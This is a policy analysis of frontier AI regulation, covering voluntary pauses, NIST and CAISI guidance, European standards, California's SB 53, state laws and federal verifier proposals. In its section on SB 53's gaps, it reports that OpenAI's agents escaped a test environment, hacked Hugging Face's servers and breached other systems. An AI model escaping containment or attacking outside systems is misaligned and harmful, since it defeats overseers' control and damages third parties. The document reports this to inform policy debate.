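The best recent evidence for voluntary restraint comes from OpenAI, which announced in August 2026 that it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) connects the pause to a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also introduced a rule that automated monitors must alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the teams cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run immediately.

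In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests. No regulator or court had ordered the tests or the decision to shelve the release. The case shows that a company can put safety ahead of releasing a flagship model, even though such delays are expensive.

OpenAI decided when the pause would end and which test results were bad enough to stop a release. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company was rewriting its safety framework at the time, most of which dated from 2023. Axios added that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping development.

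California's disclosure law, SB 53, had been in force since 1 January 2026, so none of this evidence cleanly tests how well voluntary commitments work on their own. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, uses definitions from that law and from the EU's AI Act. The prospect of enforcement may have made companies more careful, or it may have encouraged them to promise less, since a broken promise could now lead to a fine. Zhu found that companies' accounts missed 60% of material changes in the revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% in those completed afterwards, but eight revisions are far too few to show that the law had any effect.

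### What NIST and CAISI have produced

In August 2024, Lofgren complained that the guidance SB 1047 relied on had not been written. She was nearly right. Less than two weeks earlier, the US AI Safety Institute had published a first draft of guidelines on managing the misuse of powerful models, and it issued a second draft in January 2025. The guidelines deal with frontier problems much more directly than NIST's general framework. They advise developers to work out who might misuse a model and how, protect it from theft, measure the danger before release and watch for misuse afterwards.

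The institute also signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models for testing. Wang and colleagues found no other company among the 16 with a comparable arrangement to share information with government.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the institute into CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and gave it more responsibility for competitiveness and national security. CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that September, and in January 2026 NIST released draft advice on running automated benchmark tests. Lofgren's complaint has less force now that developers can find official advice on how to test a model. But these documents, like NIST's general framework, do not specify which result should stop a release.

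The White House finalised a separate framework for voluntary testing in August 2026, but by 10 September it had not published the text. Secrecy may be justified for the details of a weapons test, but withholding the framework removes one of the main advantages of a standard, because other developers cannot adopt it and the public cannot tell whether participating companies have followed it.

### Europe's late standards

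The claim that standards bodies are slow is easiest to test in Europe, where the AI Act depends on them. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards that developers of high-risk systems could follow to gain a presumption of conformity with the Act. The two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a revised deadline of August 2025.

The legal duties were due to apply from August 2026, but companies complained that they could not prepare without the standards. The Commission proposed a postponement, and EU governments gave it final approval in June 2026. The late standards had helped delay binding duties by more than a year. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

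This evidence bears less directly on frontier models because the Act mostly defines high-risk systems by their use, such as sorting job applications, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Independent experts, supported by the Commission, took less than a year to draft a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can meet those rules. So the EU could apply duties to frontier developers without waiting for CEN and CENELEC.

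Standards bodies and legislatures also work at more similar speeds than critics of standards bodies suggest. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, about as long as CEN and CENELEC have now spent on its standards. NIST finished its risk framework in 18 months. Company frameworks change fastest. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between February and July 2026. Companies can therefore respond quickly when a new danger appears, but they can also easily withdraw a promise.

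A legislature can guard against late standards by writing a duty that applies whether or not they exist. The EU wrote its duty this way, since companies could have shown compliance by other means, but it still postponed the duty when the standards were late.

### Who sits on the committee

The second charge is that companies control the bodies meant to constrain them. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the CEN-CENELEC committee on AI in January 2025. It found that 55% of the 143 members worked for companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. Microsoft and IBM had several members each.

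Gardhouse and colleagues similarly warn that, across the Act as a whole, industry's role in writing the standards and the discretion given to providers could weaken the limits on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. This is plausible. An engineer whose employer pays for months of meetings can shape every paragraph of a standard, while a consumer group may be able to afford only one part-time delegate. A technical definition can also remove a demanding requirement without attracting press coverage.

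But the membership count does not prove influence, because it does not show which passages company representatives changed or whether their changes weakened the standard. Companies also disagree with one another, since a business that buys AI systems may want stricter rules than the one that sells them. National standards bodies, not individual committee members, vote on the final text. To show capture, a researcher would need to compare successive drafts with the amendments companies proposed, and outsiders rarely have access to those documents.

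Standards committees have good reason to include company engineers, because without their expertise a committee might write requirements that nobody can meet. But that expertise does not justify letting the engineers decide how much risk the public should accept.

Companies lobby legislatures too, as the August amendments to SB 1047 showed. The difference is that Anthropic's letters and every version of the bill are public, so anyone can compare the changes the company requested with the ones the legislature made.

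### Britain's missing bill

Britain is an example of how legislation can stall even after a government has committed to it. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the developers of the most powerful AI models. After winning the election, the new government said in the July 2024 King's Speech, which sets out plans for new laws, that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. It has repeatedly delayed the bill since then.

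In the meantime, Britain has relied on voluntary cooperation. It set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. The institute published its first results from testing leading models in May 2024, before the government had promised a bill. Voluntary access gave officials direct experience of frontier models that they could not have gained by waiting for Parliament. But they still have no statutory power to require a developer to hand over a model for testing, or to stop its release if the results are alarming.

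## The record of binding laws and the bills before Congress

California legislated faster than Britain. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. Their June 2025 report (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2025) did not endorse any particular bill, but its approach became known as "trust but verify". In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain that companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices but makes them disclose evidence and gives officials ways to check it. In July 2025 Wiener expanded SB 53, until then a bill about whistleblowers and public computing, to follow the report. Newsom signed it in September.

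### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must:

- publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it every year
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators
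- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months
- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company classed as "large", and far less than the $10 million or more that SB 1047 would have allowed for a first violation. But the state can seek the SB 53 penalty before anyone is hurt, whereas SB 1047's fines required harm or an imminent threat. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish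 basic facts about their models, although the penalty clause names only large ones.

The law gives standards a modest role. A framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A developer could adopt NIST's advice on one risk and its own method on another. But if it writes NIST's method into its framework, it must follow that method or risk a fine, so a developer can make a voluntary standard binding on itself. The Office of Emergency Services may also accept a federal law or guidance document in place of California's incident-reporting rules, if the federal version is about as strict or stricter. A developer that chose this option would break California law if it ignored the federal guidance.

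Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 because it relied on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. That phrase exaggerates the difference, since SB 1047's final text left most precautions to the developer. The larger change was that SB 53 dropped the duty of reasonable care, the ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model and the compulsory audits. The result was close to what Anthropic had requested in 2024. Anthropic also expected competition to push companies to cut back their safety programmes unless disclosure was compulsory for all of them.

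Anthropic described SB 53's requirements as formalising what leading companies already did. That was mostly right, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that no major developer was then publishing risk assessments for models it used only internally. SB 53 does not require developers to publish those assessments, but the state now receives a summary of them.

Critics have focused on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Legislators removed an earlier draft's requirement for annual outside audits starting in 2030. They also narrowed whistleblower protections, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The new protection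 covers only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer outside the safety team who discovered a problem would have to rely on older, more general law.

A company can still weaken its framework without state approval, but it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement would make the unexplained changes that Zhu found harder to defend.

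The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for using existing standards and leaving room to experiment. Both organisations usually favour light regulation, so their support suggests a disclosure law can win over some people who would reject a bill like SB 1047.

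### The hack that fell outside the law

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the incident and that Wiener regards this as a mistake.

The gap comes from the definition of a critical safety incident. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was reported hurt. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can count without an injury, but only if the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes a July 2025 draft in which losing control of a model also counted if it damaged property or financial interests. That draft might well have covered the hack.

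California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under older laws, the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and that the company admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI's reply that it takes the problem seriously and has strengthened its safeguards. The company also objected that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major lab has identified.

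No court has ruled on these allegations. The suit shows that a state can act against a frontier developer without a frontier AI statute, as the negligence cases suggest. But the state filed it four months after the attack, and the attorney general complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. A clear reporting duty would have given officials some of the information they sought automatically.

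There is little other evidence on enforcement. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that a watchdog accused OpenAI in February of violating SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and that the company denied it. There are no public reports of a fine under the law and no reliable figures on compliance costs. The state's first summary of incident reports is not due until 2027.

It is hard to tell which companies the law covers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a May 2026 list of only three models estimated to exceed 10^26 operations in training, all made by OpenAI or xAI. The true number is probably higher, because developers rarely publish their training compute. Anthropic, which has no model on the list, describes the law as applying to developers like itself. Still, the $500 million revenue minimum exempts startups, Andreessen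 Horowitz's chief concern in 2024, from the main duties.

### New York and Illinois followed

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, because she thought the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

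The amended act closely follows California's SB 53, including its thresholds for computing power and revenue. But it gives developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report most incidents, and it allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Unlike SB 53, it has no special protection for whistleblowers, as Botero and Zweifel-Keegan also point out in *The new frontier*. Perhaps the most important difference is that New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, so the duties could become more detailed without another vote.

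In July 2026, Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. California and New York had both considered mandatory outside checks but dropped them.

### Europe's code and China's standards

The EU's duties are broader, and its penalties are much larger. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain good security. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk", and it lets the European AI Office designate smaller models. CSIS counted around fifteen models between the two thresholds. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million.

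Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice as a guide to meeting these duties, and Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical risk mitigation. Most leading Western developers signed the Code in 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

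Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties also apply to Meta, which did not sign. Companies can demonstrate compliance by following the code or show by other means that their practices are adequate. Following the code carries less legal weight than a presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for formal European standards. The code requires outside evaluation unless a model resembles one already considered safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

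The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, but there is little public evidence yet of how it has used that power. Incident reporting already looks uncertain. The Institute for Law and AI says in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software repository, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about its agent's breach of an Australian health portal. The institute attributes this partly to doubt over what the Act counts as a reportable incident. California's law is very different from the EU's, but both left room for a serious hack to go unreported.

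Other countries mostly lack comparable rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that, of the twenty jurisdictions examined, only the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. The sample excluded the United States and China.

China combines binding rules with detailed national standards. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require many generative AI services offered to the public to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, specifies how to test these services, including how often a model should refuse prohibited questions. Companies are formally free to depart from a recommended standard, but officials use these tests when deciding on registration, so companies face strong pressure to comply. The tests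 mostly concern prohibited content, such as political material, discrimination and privacy violations. TC260's guidance on catastrophic risks is less binding.

### Can Congress replace the state laws?

In May 2025, before most of these state laws existed, the House approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again that November through a defence bill. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general objected, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), and that attempt failed.

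President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order also created a task force to sue states and proposed withholding some federal funds. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so preemption still requires Congress or a successful court case.

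Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, argue that a few large states are imposing their preferences on the whole country. The argument has some merit, because a developer will rarely train a separate model for each state. But state frontier safety laws have so far conflicted little. New York rewrote its law to match California's, and the remaining differences mostly concern deadlines, penalties and audits. The argument is stronger for subjects on which state AI laws vary more.

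Preemption would also prevent states from correcting their mistakes. If Congress copied California's SB 53 and barred further state laws, only Congress could add hacks like the one on Hugging Face to the list of reportable incidents.

OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now wants federal legislation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the company's June 2026 blueprint, which would put the main provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, preempt the states and strengthen CAISI. The blueprint contains more specific safety duties than OpenAI's 2024 letter did. Andreessen Horowitz argued in 2025 that Congress should regulate model development and that states should focus on harmful uses.

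Two federal proposals from the summer of 2026 centre on independent verifiers, outside organisations that the government would license to check developers. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) reports that the draft would have verifiers audit frontier models for catastrophic risks twice a year and would preempt some state laws. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require similar checks on very large developers and have CAISI develop the standards for them.

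A Senate draft in September proposed a duty of care, which would bring back the central idea of SB 1047 at the federal level. Trahan revised the House proposal in November, and an outline of a separate SAFE AI Act appeared the same month.

An audit matters much less if nobody can act on a bad result. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that, according to Kalkar and colleagues, would let the government intervene only after an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk". This limit would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but it could also leave officials unable to respond when a verifier finds that a company's testing is too poor to show whether such a risk exists.

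The federal government already has other powers over frontier models. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. So without a safety statute, developers can still face sudden federal orders, and they have no published rule to help them prepare.

### Choosing the verifier

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, proposed in 2025 that governments license private bodies to set and check safety standards. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that met a body's standards would gain protection from some lawsuits over misuse of their models. Lawmakers have since adopted quite different versions of the idea.

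| Measure | Does a developer have to use a verifier? | Who approves the verifier? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, enacted September 2026 | No | The state's Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222, enacted May 2026 | No, it is a voluntary pilot | The state's Department of Consumer Protection |
| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | Yes, every year from 2028 | No approving body is named |
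| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Yes, twice a year | Mainly CAISI |
| FRONTIER AI Act, introduced July 2026 | Yes, every six months | The Commerce Department |

Connecticut's version is closest to Ball's bargain, because a company that passes can use the result as evidence in a civil case.

The main objection is that developers may shop for a lenient verifier. Suppose one verifier demands six weeks with a model and interviews with staff, while another accepts the company's own test results after a few days. If both issue the same certificate, a developer in a hurry will prefer the second. The first then loses business and has a reason to relax its methods. Illinois requires auditors to be competent and financially independent, but an auditor that is independent of its current client still needs to attract others.

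Licensing helps only if the licensing body inspects verifiers' work and withdraws licences. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees accounting firms. They also want standard contract terms and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. Kalkar and colleagues suggest paying verifiers from a common fund, so that the developer under review does not control the fee. They warn, however, that evaluators and developers' staff often come from the same small social and professional circle, a problem that changing who pays would not fix.

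The Obernolte–Trahan draft would protect verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Few organisations might accept the work without that protection, but it would also prevent victims from suing a verifier that had merely been careless, so CAISI's supervision would have to be strict.

### What the public wants

Polls consistently find support for binding rules. In spring 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 US adults whether they preferred rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or faster development with fewer rules. About 80% chose the rules.

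Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% of Americans favoured making developers meet "independent safety standards", even if that slowed AI development. They also cite a 2025 poll by Fathom in which 67% viewed independent verifiers positively and 70% called them "an important first step". They give no sample size for either poll. Fathom's results deserve more caution because it campaigns for the use of verifiers.

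Many people told interviewers they would accept slower progress in exchange for safety, but these answers don't show how much delay they would tolerate or whether the issue would change their vote. The answers also don't settle the choice between statutes and standards bodies, because someone who supports compulsory "independent safety standards" could be equally happy with a law that makes NIST's guidance binding, an annual audit like the one in Illinois, or a European presumption of conformity.
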